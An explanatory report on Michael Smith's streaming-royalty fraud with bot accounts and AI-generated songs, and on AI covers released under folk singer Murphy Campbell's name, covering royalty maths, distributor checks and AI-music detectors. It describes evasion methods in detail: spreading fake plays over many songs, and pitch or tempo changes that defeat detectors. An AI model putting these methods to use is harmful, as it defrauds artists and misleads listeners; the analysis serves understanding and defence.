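# Two North Carolina music cases: Michael Smith's streaming fraud and the AI covers of Murphy Campbell

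## How songs reach streaming services and how plays become royalties

Michael Smith and Murphy Campbell are North Carolina musicians who were both in the news in 2026 over AI-generated music. Smith, a producer and songwriter from Cornelius, used software to play AI-generated songs billions of times and collected about $8 million in royalties. A federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Campbell, who sings old Appalachian ballads, found AI covers of her songs on her own Spotify page in January 2026 and then lost revenue on her YouTube videos to a stranger's false copyright claim, according to Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026). Premier Guitar's June column *Ghost in the Machine* (2026) discussed the two cases together,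 but they have no known connection beyond the state and the theme.

Campbell's trouble began with weak checks on who may upload music and under whose name. Smith made his money from the rule streaming services use to turn plays into royalties. These services, such as Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music, play songs on demand.

### From the musician to the artist profile

Musicians don't usually send their songs to Spotify themselves. They use a distributor, a company that, according to Spotify, licenses and delivers the recording for a fee or commission and passes the royalties to the musician. Apple also works through labels and distributors, and leaves them to manage the relationship with the artist. For musicians with a record contract, the label usually arranges distribution. Everyone else can sign up with an upload service. ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music*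 names DistroKid and TuneCore as popular ones, and quotes a Spotify executive saying that self-distributed artists keep the vast majority of their royalties. Google's *Music Aggregators* points musicians to distributors that also manage Content ID, YouTube's system for matching uploaded videos against rights holders' files, which matters later in Campbell's case.

Distributors are the main companies that ask for proof of identity, and their requirements vary a lot. Roc Nation Distribution's *Identity Verification* requires every new client to submit a government ID and a live selfie before the company releases anything. LANDR's *Verifying My Identity* says that not all users have to verify. Its *Why do I need to verify my identity?* says that requests come most often when something on an account needs review, and that LANDR checks because streaming services hold distributors responsible for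 the identities behind every release.

An ID check can establish who the uploader is, but not that the uploader made the music or is the artist named on the release. It also does little against someone with a genuine career. In the panel discussion *This Masquerade* (Soni, Sinner and colleagues, 2025), Patra Sinner, general counsel of the distributor Symphonic, described Smith as a real, active artist and producer whom people in the business respected. Sinner thought this made it harder to see what was going on.

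Along with the audio, the distributor sends metadata, which includes the title, artist's name, credits and release date. Spotify's *Fixing problems with music metadata* tells artists to ask their label or distributor to correct a wrong name or credit, because Spotify displays music according to the metadata it receives. The release appears on an artist profile, the page that gathers everything credited to one artist. *Semi-Automated Music Catalog Correction Using Audio and Metadata* (2023), a research poster on cleaning up large catalogues, points out that many artists share a name and that without unique identifiers some releases will inevitably go to the wrong one. To prevent these accidental mix-ups, Spotify's *Music mixed up with another artist* recommends attaching a specific artist ID to the delivery, which some distributors can do. The ID shows which profile the sender means, but not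 whether the artist agreed to the release.

So the last check falls to the artist. Spotify's Artist Profile Protection tool notifies artists when a release arrives with their name on it and lets them take their name off eligible releases, either beforehand or up to 28 days after the release date. By default, if the artist does nothing, the release goes live with the artist listed. Spotify opened the tool to all artists only on 17 November 2026, ten months after Campbell found the covers (Houghton, 2026, *Spotify Opens Artist Profile Protection to All Artists*). Two months before Spotify did so, a journalist got AI-generated tracks onto a real musician's page and found it very easy (Maiberg, 2026, *I Hijacked a Real Artist's Spotify with AI Music*).

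A play counts toward royalties whether a person or a script uses the account, unless the service notices the difference. Smith registered his accounts in invented names. IFPI (2026), which represents the recording industry worldwide, asks distributors to check who supplies the music and services to verify that real people use the accounts. Stricter checks on uploaders would matter mostly in cases like Campbell's, and stricter checks on listeners in cases like Smith's.

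### The song and the recording

Copyright law treats a track's composition separately from its sound recording. The composition is the song's melody and words. The sound recording is one performance of the song, saved in a file. Different people can own the two, and each earns its own royalties when the track is streamed.

Campbell's repertoire makes the distinction unusually clear. "In the Pines", one of the ballads involved in her case, dates back to at least the 1870s and is in the public domain, meaning that nobody holds copyright in it. Anyone may sing it, record it and sell the recording. But when Campbell records it, as Music Business Worldwide explains, her recording can carry a copyright of its own, and that copyright is hers. (A new arrangement can also be protected, though only in what the arranger added.)

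Campbell can't object to a stranger's cover merely because it uses the same song, since she never owned the song. A stranger who claims to own the music in her video can't base that claim on the old song either, only on a recording. If the recording in the video is Campbell's own performance, the claim is false.

### Who gets paid, and what the MLC does

Spotify pays out roughly two-thirds of its music revenue. According to Spotify's guidance for artists, around four-fifths of that goes to recordings and one-fifth to compositions. Out of $15 in revenue, about $8 would go to the owners of recordings and $2 to the owners of compositions.

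Streaming services pay recording royalties to the label or distributor, which then pays the artist on whatever terms the two have agreed. When artists ask why a payment came to a particular amount, Spotify tells them it has no knowledge of those agreements.

Songwriting royalties take a different path, and in the United States they split into two parts. One part pays for the public performance of the song and goes through performing rights organisations such as ASCAP and BMI. The other, the mechanical royalty, pays for reproducing and distributing the song digitally and goes through the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a nonprofit that the US Copyright Office designated under the Music Modernization Act of 2018. The MLC began administering a blanket licence for streaming and download services in January 2021. Smith's scheme started in 2017, so the MLC can have paid him only in the later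 years of the scheme.

The MLC's *The Digital Music Royalties Landscape* lists who the MLC pays: music publishers and administrators, collecting societies, and songwriters, composers and lyricists who manage their own rights. The MLC doesn't pay performers for performing. Members register their songs, and services send in usage data and royalties every month. The MLC then matches the reported plays to the registered songs and pays out monthly. It had paid out more than $4.2 billion in total by September 2026.

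Nobody owns the tune of a public-domain ballad, so the MLC has no one to pay for it, and a singer like Campbell earns from streaming mainly through her recordings. Someone who owns both the recordings and the compositions in a large catalogue can collect royalties on both, as Smith did. *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), the US Department of Justice's indictment in his case, notes that federal rules make manipulated plays ineligible for mechanical royalties. But these rules only affect plays that somebody has identified as fake.

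### The royalty pool

No major service pays a fixed price per play. Each sets aside a share of its revenue for rights holders, the royalty pool, and divides it by share of plays:

payout = pool × own plays ÷ all plays

Spotify runs this calculation every month and separately for each country. *How is streamshare calculated?* (Spotify, 2023) gives the example of an artist with one in every 1,000 plays in Mexico, who brings in one of every $1,000 in the Mexican pool. The often-quoted "rate per play" is the total payout divided by the total number of plays, so it changes when either total changes.

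An example with invented numbers shows how fake plays affect royalties. Suppose a service in one country has 1,250 subscribers who each pay $15 a month. By Spotify's proportions, $10,000 goes into the pool for recordings and $2,500 into the pool for songs. The subscribers play 1,000,000 tracks in a month, 800 each. A singer with 20,000 of those plays has 2% of the total, so her recordings earn $200.

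Now a fraudster opens 20 accounts and has software play his own catalogue 12,500 times on each, a bit over 400 tracks a day. That adds 250,000 plays, bringing the total to 1,250,000. The singer still has 20,000 plays, so her share drops to 1.6% and her payout to $160. Because one play in five is now fake, every honest artist loses a fifth of their payout.

This slightly overstates the damage, because the bot accounts pay subscription fees too. Their 20 subscriptions cost $300, which adds $160 to the recording pool and $40 to the song pool. The singer then gets $162.56. The fraudster takes a fifth of both enlarged pools, or $2,540 if he owns the songs as well as the recordings. After paying for the subscriptions, he is $2,240 ahead, before distributor and computer costs.

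Automated streaming is profitable because a subscription has a flat price, while the number of plays it can generate is limited only by the hours in the day. At the rates in the example, an account earns back its fee after about 1,500 plays a month, or 50 a day. Fifty three-minute songs take two and a half hours, and a program can keep playing for the other twenty-one and a half.

The type of subscription also affects how much fake plays earn. Smith favoured family plans because they cost less per user than individual ones. But services can keep separate pools for family plans and other subscription types, and Spotify lists the listener's plan among the factors that affect payouts. Where the pools are separate, fake plays from family accounts dilute only the family-plan pool, which has less money per user to divide. The example is therefore not a model of what any particular scheme earned.

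Since April 2024, Spotify has also required a track to have at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months before it earns anything from the recording pool. Spotify says that tracks below this line had been earning $0.03 a month on average, and it expects the rule to discourage people from hiding fake plays by spreading them over an enormous number of songs. The fraudster in the example generates 3 million plays a year, so he could use at most 3,000 songs and still be paid for all of them. That is still a lot of songs, and the threshold doesn't apply to songwriting royalties.

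A user-centric model would address the mismatch by sending each subscriber's fee only to the artists whom that subscriber played. Jon Glass, a lawyer at Warner Music Group who spoke on the same panel as Sinner, said that Warner had made such a deal with the streaming service SoundCloud. In the example, the 20 bot accounts would then cost $300 in fees and return at most the $200 that they had put into the pools, so the scheme would lose money. Sinner applauded such efforts but expected fraud to adapt. Fraudsters could, for example, fake plays on other people's accounts, which would still earn royalties while someone else paid the fee.

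The extent of streaming fraud is uncertain. Soni and colleagues cite the data firm Beatdapp's figure that about 10% of music streaming worldwide is fraudulent. If services paid royalties on all of it, honest artists would get roughly a tenth less than they should. The true loss is probably smaller, since services withhold royalties on the fake plays they catch.

Either way, the people who lose the money can hardly see the loss. The singer in the example would find $162.56 on her statement instead of $200, with no drop in her own plays to explain it, and a real service spreads the loss over far more artists. Katherine Reilly, who as a federal prosecutor supervised the filing of the charges against Smith, told the panel that each artist was losing fractions of a cent. She thought this was part of why the fraud could go on for so long.

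## How Michael Smith's bots and AI songs collected royalties, 2017 to 2024

Most public knowledge of Smith's methods comes from the 2024 indictment, in which the US Department of Justice quoted his emails at length. The indictment gives the prosecution's account, but Smith has since pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that he told the judge, "I broke the law, I lied". The outline is therefore no longer in dispute, but the individual numbers are less certain, because a plea to one count doesn't confirm all of them and a few are inconsistent with each other.

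### The bot accounts

Smith needed a large number of subscriptions that seemed to belong to different people. Signing up was tedious, so he paid people abroad and associates in the United States to do it. By May 2017 he was emailing one associate to ask for accounts with made-up names and addresses.

The payments also had to look as if they came from many customers. According to the indictment, Smith got debit cards from a Manhattan company that supplies them to businesses for their staff, claiming that dozens of invented people were his employees. Between about 2020 and 2023 he loaded more than $1.3 million of his royalties onto the cards to pay for subscriptions to the services he was defrauding. That is about a sixth of the $8 million he later agreed to return.

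Software running on rented cloud computers then played Smith's songs on the accounts around the clock, and he took steps to hide that one person controlled them all.

Smith's early methods did not require AI. Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026) reports that, according to his lawyers, he started in 2017 by having bots play his own catalogue. Prosecutors describe him as a musician with a small catalogue and say that he also used a music publicist's catalogue early in the scheme. Later he tried to sell fake plays to other musicians for a fee or a share of their royalties.

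### Smith's estimate of October 2017

On 20 October 2017 Smith emailed himself a calculation of what the operation could earn. He had 52 accounts with cloud computing services and ran 20 bot accounts on each. He thought that each bot account could play about 636 songs a day, and that a play earned half a cent on average. The calculation, as it appears in the indictment, goes:

52 × 20 = 1,040 bot accounts

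1,040 × 636 = 661,440 plays a day

661,440 × $0.005 = $3,307.20 a day

This comes to $99,216 over 30 days and $1,207,128 over 365 days, which would take about 241 million plays. Smith's multiplication is correct throughout.

The inputs are less certain. To reach 636 plays in a day, an account has to start a new song every 2 minutes and 16 seconds nonstop, so the estimate doesn't allow for crashes or for accounts that a service shuts down. The half cent was Smith's guess at an average across services. He also didn't subtract costs, although 1,040 subscriptions would have been expensive.

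The email gives Smith's estimate of what his setup could earn, rather than what he received. News reports sometimes presented the estimates as results. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2024) reported that the accounts generated about 661,000 plays a day and that the plays yielded $1.2 million a year.

Still, the estimate was roughly right. In June 2019 Smith told two associates that the fake plays were earning around $110,000 a month, about a tenth more than he had projected. If he was still getting half a cent per play, that would take 22 million plays a month, or roughly 730,000 a day. But it had taken him until then to earn that much, and by that time he had a new source of songs.

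### Why he needed more songs

Smith's calculation left out how many different songs the accounts would play. This turned out to be the main constraint.

If Smith had only two albums of 12 songs each, 661,440 plays a day would mean 27,560 daily plays per song, all from listeners who never stop and never play anyone better known. A streaming service would almost certainly notice. Spread over 10,000 songs, the same plays come to about 66 per song per day. Over 200,000 songs, they come to three or four, about what an obscure artist with a few loyal fans might get.

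In an email of 4 October 2018, Smith told two associates that to avoid trouble they needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". In May 2019 he complained that when a single song got too many plays, "it comes down", which suggests he had seen it happen.

(Prosecutors overstate the effect in the indictment. They write that if a billion fake plays are spread over tens of thousands of songs, each song gets only a couple of plays. Over 50,000 songs, it would actually be 20,000 plays each. Their argument survives the correction, since 20,000 plays over five years is only about 11 a day.)

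The publicist's catalogue and whatever Smith got from selling fake plays to other musicians were both too small for this. He needed to own outright more songs than any songwriter could write.

### The AI supplier

In 2018 Smith began working with the chief executive of an AI music company and with a music promoter. Prosecutors call both of them co-conspirators but don't name them, and the indictment charges only Smith.

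The bots began playing AI songs around October 2018. By 18 October, Smith was reporting hundreds of thousands of plays. The promoter called these first plays a "proof of concept" and replied that they had proved the model worked, apparently meaning the business model.

Smith and the chief executive signed a contract dated 1 February 2019. The AI company would supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month, and Smith would own all the rights in them. He would pay the company the greater of $2,000 a month or 15% of the songs' streaming revenue. Full ownership let him collect royalties on both the compositions and the recordings.

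These terms made songs very cheap. In a month with $110,000 in revenue, the supplier's 15% would be $16,500, which is $16.50 a song if the company delivered 1,000 songs and $1.65 if it delivered 10,000. Smith may have paid less in practice, since his June 2019 email put the shares of the chief executive and the promoter at 10% each. Buying 200,000 songs from human musicians at even $50 each would have cost him $10 million, more than the $8 million he gave up in the end.

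Prosecutors say the company was soon delivering thousands of songs a week, close to or above the contract's upper limit. At 10,000 a month, Smith would have received 120,000 songs in a year, so the indictment's total of "hundreds of thousands" is plausible for an arrangement that lasted several years.

The files arrived with random letters and numbers for names. Smith made up random titles and artist names so that the songs would look like the work of many real musicians. The indictment lists 25 consecutive titles from near the end of the alphabet, including "Zygotic Washstands" and "Zyme Bedewing". The artists include "Calm Baseball", "Calorie Event" and "Camel Edible". These names might have looked suspicious to a person browsing the catalogue, but Smith used bots to play the songs.

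According to Novaknown, Billboard reported that hundreds of Smith's songs listed the chief executive of an AI music company as a co-writer. The executive responded with shock and has not been charged. A writing credit on one of Smith's songs doesn't show that the person took part in the fraud, especially since Smith freely invented other details of his releases.

### What "AI music" meant in 2018

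Smith's earliest AI songs probably had no generated singing. Commercial generators in 2018, such as Jukedeck and Amper, mostly produced instrumental background music in a chosen style, mood and length. Suno and Udio, the best-known generators that turn a typed description into a convincing pop song, opened to the public only in 2023 and 2024. Prosecutors don't describe the supplier's software in the indictment, but its output seems to have been modest at first. In August 2020 the supplier's chief executive wrote to Smith that the songs were now 10 to 20 times better and that the company could also generate vocals.

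In March 2019 the chief executive emailed Smith to remind him that what they were making was "not 'music,' it's 'instant music'", and added a winking face. The email shows that he did not think people would choose to hear the songs. On its own it doesn't show that he knew about the bots, since plenty of legitimate companies sell forgettable background music in bulk. Smith's email of June 2019 is more damaging, because he told the chief executive and the promoter how many plays they had reached and what each of them was earning, and asked for another 10,000 songs so that he could "spread this out more".

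Better songs would have been useful to Smith even without a human audience. Prosecutors argue that the improvement made services less likely to detect the scheme, presumably because a track that sounds like ordinary music attracts less attention from anyone who checks it.

In the US Department of Justice's announcement of Smith's sentencing, US Attorney Jamie McDonald said Smith had exploited "super intelligence technology", a strange description of instrumental filler from 2018. The technology had to produce distinct files quickly and cheaply, but it didn't have to be good. Smith had his accounts, software and earnings estimate at least a year before the first AI songs.

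Still, AI let the scheme grow much larger. Without it, Smith's catalogue was so small that large numbers of plays stood out, and he had already tried the obvious ways to enlarge it. AI gave him enough songs to keep the plays on each one low while the total rose into the billions. He might eventually have found another source of cheap recordings, but judging by the emails, he spent much of 2018 looking for one.

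### How large the scheme became

By 5 June 2019, Smith was celebrating 88 million total plays. In February 2024, he boasted in another email that his music had generated more than 4 billion plays and $12 million since 2019.

The indictment gives two figures for the number of accounts at the scheme's height. In the overview, prosecutors write that Smith used over a thousand bot accounts simultaneously, but later they write that he had as many as 10,000 active accounts at certain points. Both could be true if only some of the accounts were playing music at any one moment. But Smith already had 1,040 accounts in October 2017, so "over a thousand" is a very cautious description of the peak. *Music Streaming Fraudster Gets 18 Months in Prison After Using Bots* (Cowen, 2026) gives the higher figure. It also quotes prosecutors as saying that the songs were "generally created" with AI, so some may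 not have been.

Figures from a single month support the idea that Smith had thousands of accounts. In April 2023, bots on YouTube Music family plans played his songs 80.9 million times. Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs* attributes this number, which isn't in the 2024 indictment, to the Justice Department. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) also reports it for one month of 2023. That is about 2.7 million plays a day, four times what Smith had estimated for all his accounts in 2017. If each account still managed 636 plays a day, he would have needed about 4,200 accounts for this part of the operation alone.

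According to Tom's Hardware, the Justice Department said Smith's plays came to nearly nine times those of Taylor Swift's whole catalogue. Novaknown puts her total at 9.3 million, which fits, since Smith's 80.9 million is 8.7 times that.

Both numbers in Novaknown's table are for family-plan plays on YouTube Music. They leave out people who listened to Swift on individual plans, and everyone who listened on Spotify, Apple Music or Amazon Music. Smith bought mostly family plans, so his plays were concentrated in the category prosecutors counted, while Swift's were spread across every kind of subscription. Smith's total audience, including bots, was not nine times Swift's, but the comparison does show how badly he distorted the family-plan figures on YouTube Music. Where a service pays family-plan plays out of a separate pool, the damage to the other artists in that pool would be much greater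 than an industry-wide average suggests.

Smith needed far more plays to make his money than he had expected in 2017, when he assumed he would earn half a cent per play. At that rate, the 80.9 million plays would have brought in about $400,000 in a month from one service, which seems too high. In 2024 he boasted of earning $12 million from 4 billion plays, an average of 0.3 cents, and he may have exaggerated. The indictment put his total at more than $10 million, and the figure by the time of sentencing was $8,091,843.64, according to Novaknown. If the 4 billion plays are real and he received only the $8 million, the average falls to about 0.2 cents. Cheap family plans may account for part of the drop, and payments that services withheld may account for more of it.

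### The warnings

The first warning described in the indictment came before any of the AI songs. On 6 March 2018, a distributor in Manhattan told Smith that one of his songs fit the pattern of streaming abuse. Smith asked the company to release the song anyway and wrote that he had no intention of committing fraud.

In October 2018 the same distributor told him that several services had reported abuse and that it planned to take his releases down everywhere. Smith called this "absolutely wrong and crazy" and asked how he could appeal. Prosecutors don't say whether the distributor did so, but by March 2019 Smith was working with a different one.

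That March, one of the streaming services told the new distributor that it believed Smith had faked plays. Smith denied doing anything to inflate the plays on "my two albums". He then wrote to the service, accused it of slander and demanded proof. He suggested that the promotion companies he had hired, which claimed to be legitimate, might be to blame for anything that looked artificial.

The dates don't establish Novaknown's claim that the distributor's warning of October 2018 "told him how to avoid the next one". Novaknown bases this on Smith's email about needing a ton of content, which he wrote in the same month. But that email is from 4 October, and prosecutors date the warning only to around October, so Smith may have written first. He had also begun working with the AI supplier at some point in 2018, possibly before either event. His email of 26 December 2018 is better evidence that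 enforcement shaped his plans. In it, he wrote that they needed a lot of songs fast to get around "the anti fraud policies these guys are all using now".

The first warning concerned a single song, and the one in March 2019 concerned two albums. Fake plays stand out in catalogues that small. The indictment mentions no further warning until 2023, although Smith moved hundreds of thousands of AI songs through the same services in the meantime. Prosecutors present the warnings as examples, so there may have been others, but the gap is what one would expect if spreading the plays across many songs helped Smith avoid detection.

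### The MLC stops paying

In March and April 2023 the MLC halted its payments to Smith and confronted him. His representatives replied in a series of emails. On 17 March one representative wrote that Smith categorically denied manipulating plays. The representative also complained that MLC employees had refused to provide any documentation.

By 23 March the dispute had shifted to who wrote the songs. A representative told the MLC that a colleague had explained how Smith could compose and record so quickly, and insisted that Smith was the "human" author. On 27 April a representative repeated that the works were human-authored and not AI-generated. US copyright law protects only works with a human author, so this claim was relevant to whether Smith was entitled to any songwriting royalties, even on plays by real people.

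The representatives said that Smith's promoters also worked with the major labels and used only standard industry practices. Smith had been more cautious in 2019, when he wrote only that the promoters claimed to be legitimate.

Prosecutors say Smith knew all of these statements were false. They don't say how much the representatives knew. According to Cooke, prosecutor Nicholas Chiuchiolo later reminded the judge that Smith had lied when services questioned him about his plays.

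### Why the money kept flowing

In his messages to the streaming service that accused him in March 2019, Smith complained that it had withheld money from him and asked it to reinstate his music. So at least one service had taken his music down and stopped paying for some of it four years before the MLC acted. Novaknown's claim that the services kept paying him from the first warnings until his arrest is therefore too broad.

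But he had other sources of income. The indictment mentions four streaming services and at least three distributors, and the MLC and the performing rights organisations paid songwriting royalties separately. Nothing in the record suggests that the others had to act when one of them caught him. On 3 March 2023, two weeks before the first MLC email, Smith promised a distributor in Florida that he would not engage in fraudulent streaming.

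The MLC's decision also covered only mechanical royalties, a small part of the total. The much larger recording royalties went through distributors and didn't depend on the MLC. The 80.9 million plays on YouTube Music date from April 2023, after the MLC had confronted Smith, so he evidently still thought the bots were worth running.

Smith's denials probably also delayed action against him. He kept asking for proof, and the companies were reluctant to share it. They may have had good reason, since a fraudster who learns which pattern exposed him can change it. But they may not have needed proof. The Manhattan distributor's terms banned whatever the company judged, "in [its] sole discretion", to be streaming manipulation. Under those terms, it could have dropped Smith in March 2018 on suspicion alone. Instead it warned him, and seven months later it was still only planning to remove his music.

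The companies may have been patient partly because they weren't losing much of their own money. A bank that misses a fraud usually has to cover the loss, whereas a streaming service that misses one pays out about the same total as before, only to different people. The services weren't indifferent, since several of them reported Smith to his distributor in 2018. But musicians had the most to gain from stopping him, and unlike the companies, they couldn't see his accounts.

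## AI covers under Murphy Campbell's name, January to March 2026

Unlike the musicians who lost money to Smith's bots, Murphy Campbell could see what had happened to her. Around early January 2026, she discovered AI covers under her name on her own Spotify page. Campbell sings traditional Appalachian songs with a banjo and wants to preserve the music of Yancey and Mitchell counties, where her family comes from. On her 19th birthday, in 2025, she came across a lost collection of ballads from the area. According to WFAE's public-radio profile *They live in these songs* (2026), her distant relatives wrote some of the ballads, and some had not been sung for a century. In early March 2026, she was raising money to record them in a church near her great-grandparents' graves.

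### The covers and their removal

In January 2026 Campbell noticed several songs on her Spotify profile, including "The Four Marys" and "Cuba", that she had recorded but never uploaded there. The vocals sounded wrong. In *A folk musician became a target for AI fakes*, published by The Verge, O'Brien (2026) reported that Campbell concluded someone had taken the performances from her YouTube videos, made AI covers of them and released the covers under her name. In a video that Rude Vulture quotes, Campbell said an entity called Timeless Sounds IR had uploaded the covers to all the major platforms. O'Brien's article gives the name as Timeless IR.

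It took her some time to get the tracks removed. "I became a pest," she told O'Brien. By early April they seemed to be gone from Apple Music and YouTube Music, but O'Brien could still find at least one on Spotify, now on a second artist profile also called Murphy Campbell.

The second profile may exist because Spotify treated the covers as an accidental mix-up between two artists with the same name. Moving a release to a separate page makes sense in that case, but an imitation moved this way stays online under the same name, where people searching for the real singer can still find it.

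### What is known about the source

Nobody has publicly identified the person behind Timeless Sounds IR. A distributor must have delivered the covers, and it presumably knows where it sent the royalties. Rude Vulture reported that the distributor was Vydia, which another user later used to claim revenue from Campbell's videos. Vydia's founder, Roy LaManna, told O'Brien that the company had no connection to Timeless Sounds IR or the covers. If LaManna is right, the distributor is also unknown. The latest coverage of Campbell's case seems to be Premier Guitar's June 2026 column.

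Campbell's explanation of where the covers came from is an inference, but it is plausible, and the choice of songs supports it. An unrelated singer with the same name is very unlikely to have recorded the same traditional songs by chance, so whoever made the covers almost certainly knew Campbell's music.

But that person didn't necessarily feed her recordings to a model. "The Four Marys" is an old Scottish ballad whose words are easy to find, and a song generator can sing any words a user types in. If the cover and the video have the same verses in the same order, with the same pauses and small departures from the usual tune, the cover probably came from the video. O'Brien doesn't report comparing them. Campbell, who knows her own arrangements better than anyone, does say that the AI mimicked her playing.

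### How people make AI covers

Voice conversion changes who seems to be singing. The software first learns a person's voice from recordings. It then takes someone else's vocal performance, separates the words and melody from the sound of that singer's voice, and rebuilds the performance in the voice it has learned. People use it to make famous singers appear to perform songs they never sang. Free tools have been available for years.

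A song generator can also take a recording as input. Suno's *Introducing Covers* describes a feature that accepts anything from a voice memo to a finished track and puts it in a new style, keeping the melody but allowing the singer and instruments to change. Suno restricts the feature to the user's own songs, according to its help page *What is a Cover?*, and users who upload audio must agree to terms stating that they own it. Suno also has filters meant to recognise other people's songs, but GigaLaw's *Despite Copyright Policy, Suno Creates AI Versions of Popular Songs* describes them as incredibly easy to fool with free software. The filters seem unlikely to recognise a banjo player's home videos if they miss songs by Beyoncé.

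In February 2026 the British singer Benedict Cork posted part of an unfinished song on TikTok. Within days a complete version was on streaming services under the name Eduardo Arguelles. Chow (2026) reports in *AI Slop Is Flooding Streaming—and Musicians Are Fighting Back* that someone had run the clip through an AI generator, which added instruments, backing vocals, a second verse and a bridge. Cork wished he had written some of the new lyrics himself.

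A generator can also work from a text description alone. When PolitiFact asked Suno and Udio for a song in the style of Taylor Swift, both services blocked the request. Both produced a song when the prompt instead described a 35-year-old pop singer with a young, mostly female audience. A prompt could just as easily describe a young woman singing a mountain ballad with a banjo.

### Was it a voice clone?

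Music Business Worldwide and others have described the covers as clones of Campbell's voice. Her own descriptions don't all fit this. In the video she said the AI had mimicked her voice, but she has also called the result a "warbled, metallic mess" with a voice like a "bro-country singer".

Cloning also fits poorly with her theory about the source. If someone ran her own performance of "The Four Marys" through voice-conversion software trained on her voice, the output would be roughly the same performance. Voice conversion would make sense if the uploader wanted to replace her voice with someone else's, for example to keep the recording from matching the original, or if another person had sung the songs and the software had changed that person's voice to hers. A song generator that kept her melody and generated a new voice would explain both the choice of songs and the strange voice.

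The sound quality doesn't show whether the tracks used a clone of Campbell's voice, since a bad voice clone and a bad generated song can both sound metallic. The tracks may also have differed from each other. "AI cover" is the safer term because it doesn't imply that the singer sounds like Campbell. Whether the tracks imitated her voice could matter if she ever relied on a law against voice imitation, but it matters much less for the harm to her on Spotify, because her name was on the tracks and anyone who didn't know her singing had no reason to doubt that they were hers.

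### How far to trust AI-music detectors

O'Brien ran "The Four Marys" through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably AI-generated. The results support Campbell's belief that AI made the track, but they don't show whether the AI worked from her videos. The article doesn't name the detectors, so it is unclear how strong this evidence is.

Many detectors look for traces that the generator leaves in the sound. Music generators typically compose in a compressed form and then expand the result into audio. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* that this expansion usually leaves faint peaks of energy at predictable frequencies. The positions of the peaks depend on the network's design, not on the music or the training data. A detector can average a track's frequencies over time, subtract the smooth background and compare the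 remaining peaks with a known pattern. An earlier detector of this kind was more than 99% accurate on unaltered tracks.

Unfortunately, the peaks are easy to move. If someone speeds up a track by 10%, a peak at 8,000 Hz moves to 8,800 Hz and one at 11,200 Hz moves to 12,320 Hz, so a detector that looks in the original places finds nothing. Dugelay and colleagues solve this with a logarithmic frequency scale, on which multiplying every frequency by 1.1 shifts every peak by the same distance:

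log(1.1 × f) = log(f) + log(1.1)

The pattern stays intact, so their detector slides a template along the scale until it fits, which also shows how much someone changed the speed. The detector remained near-perfect at speeds from 0.7 to 1.4 times the original, but it works less well on pitch shifts that don't change the tempo.

Other detectors learn from examples what AI music looks like in a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each frequency is at each moment. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detectors of both kinds on human music and the output of ten generators. The best spectrogram detectors classified 99.5% to 99.8% of tracks correctly when the test tracks came from the same sources as the training tracks.

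The detectors did much worse on unfamiliar human music. Liu and colleagues tested their detectors on songs uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010, long before today's AI generators existed. The best spectrogram detector, AST, labelled about 20% of them as AI, and most of the others mislabelled more than 40%. A detector developed at the streaming service Deezer wrongly flagged only about 6%, but it missed a lot of AI music from generators it hadn't been trained on.

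Detectors also miss AI tracks after ordinary processing. The table shows the share of AI tracks that five of the detectors in Liu and colleagues' test mistook for human music. The first column is closest to an AI cover made from a real performance, because a generator made those tracks by remixing human recordings.

| Detector | AI remix of a human track | AI track saved as MP3 | AI track with altered pitch or tempo |
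|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+Spec | 0.0% | 0.9% | 11.3% |
| AST | 4.8% | 24.9% | 4.2% |
| Deezer | 36.8% | 12.3% | 93.6% |
| Ircam Amplify | 39.6% | 63.6% | 42.1% |
| Resemble AI | 21.0% | 27.7% | 29.8% |

Ircam Amplify and Resemble AI are commercial services that a journalist might well use, but a positive result means something very different from each. On unaltered tracks, Ircam Amplify caught 71.1% of the AI music, and its precision of 98.6% implies that it wrongly flagged only about 2% of the human music. A positive result was therefore around 30 times as likely for an AI track as for a human one, which is fairly strong evidence. Resemble AI flagged 70.8% of the human tracks and, judging by its overall score, only about 65% of the AI tracks, so a positive result from it would be very weak evidence that the track was human.

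A second detector adds limited evidence, because both may be reacting to the same feature of the sound. O'Brien doesn't mention running Campbell's own video of "The Four Marys" through the same two detectors, which would have been a good control. If they had flagged the video too, their result for the cover would not have been evidence that it was AI-generated.

The track could instead have been an edited copy of Campbell's recording, made without AI. Lowering the pitch of a woman's voice can make it sound like a man's, and heavy processing can make it sound metallic. In *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task*, Moroşanu, Cecan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to tell AI versions of songs on YouTube from ordinary edits of the same songs, such as remixes and slowed-down copies. On songs not used in training, its balanced accuracy (the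 average of its success rates on the two groups) was 81%. When it classified ten-second clips one at a time, it labelled 28% of the edited clips as AI. Campbell would probably have recognised her own performance at the wrong pitch, so an edited copy seems less likely than an AI cover.

Detectors can also use a song's lyrics instead of its sound. *AI-Generated Song Detection via Lyrics Transcripts* (Frohmann, Epure and colleagues, 2025) found that a sound-based detector trained on songs from Suno did only slightly better than chance on songs from Udio, while detectors that used a transcript of the lyrics lost little accuracy. Lyrics-based detection is promising for new songs, but it doesn't help with "The Four Marys" because people wrote its words centuries ago.

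The error rates may soon be out of date, because a detector trained on Suno's older models may do worse on the output of its new ones. Suno launched the new models in September 2026 under agreements with Warner and BMG, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026).

404 Media's *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In* reports that Suno and Udio put inaudible watermarks in the music they generate, which in theory would make it easy for Spotify to label these tracks. If either company found its watermark in "The Four Marys", that would be much better evidence of AI generation than the results from O'Brien's two detectors. Finding neither watermark wouldn't rule out AI, because the uploader could have used a different tool.

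AI probably made the covers. The main evidence is that Campbell knows how she sounds, and that someone had released tracks in her name that she never made. The detector results add a little support.

### Mix-ups and impersonation

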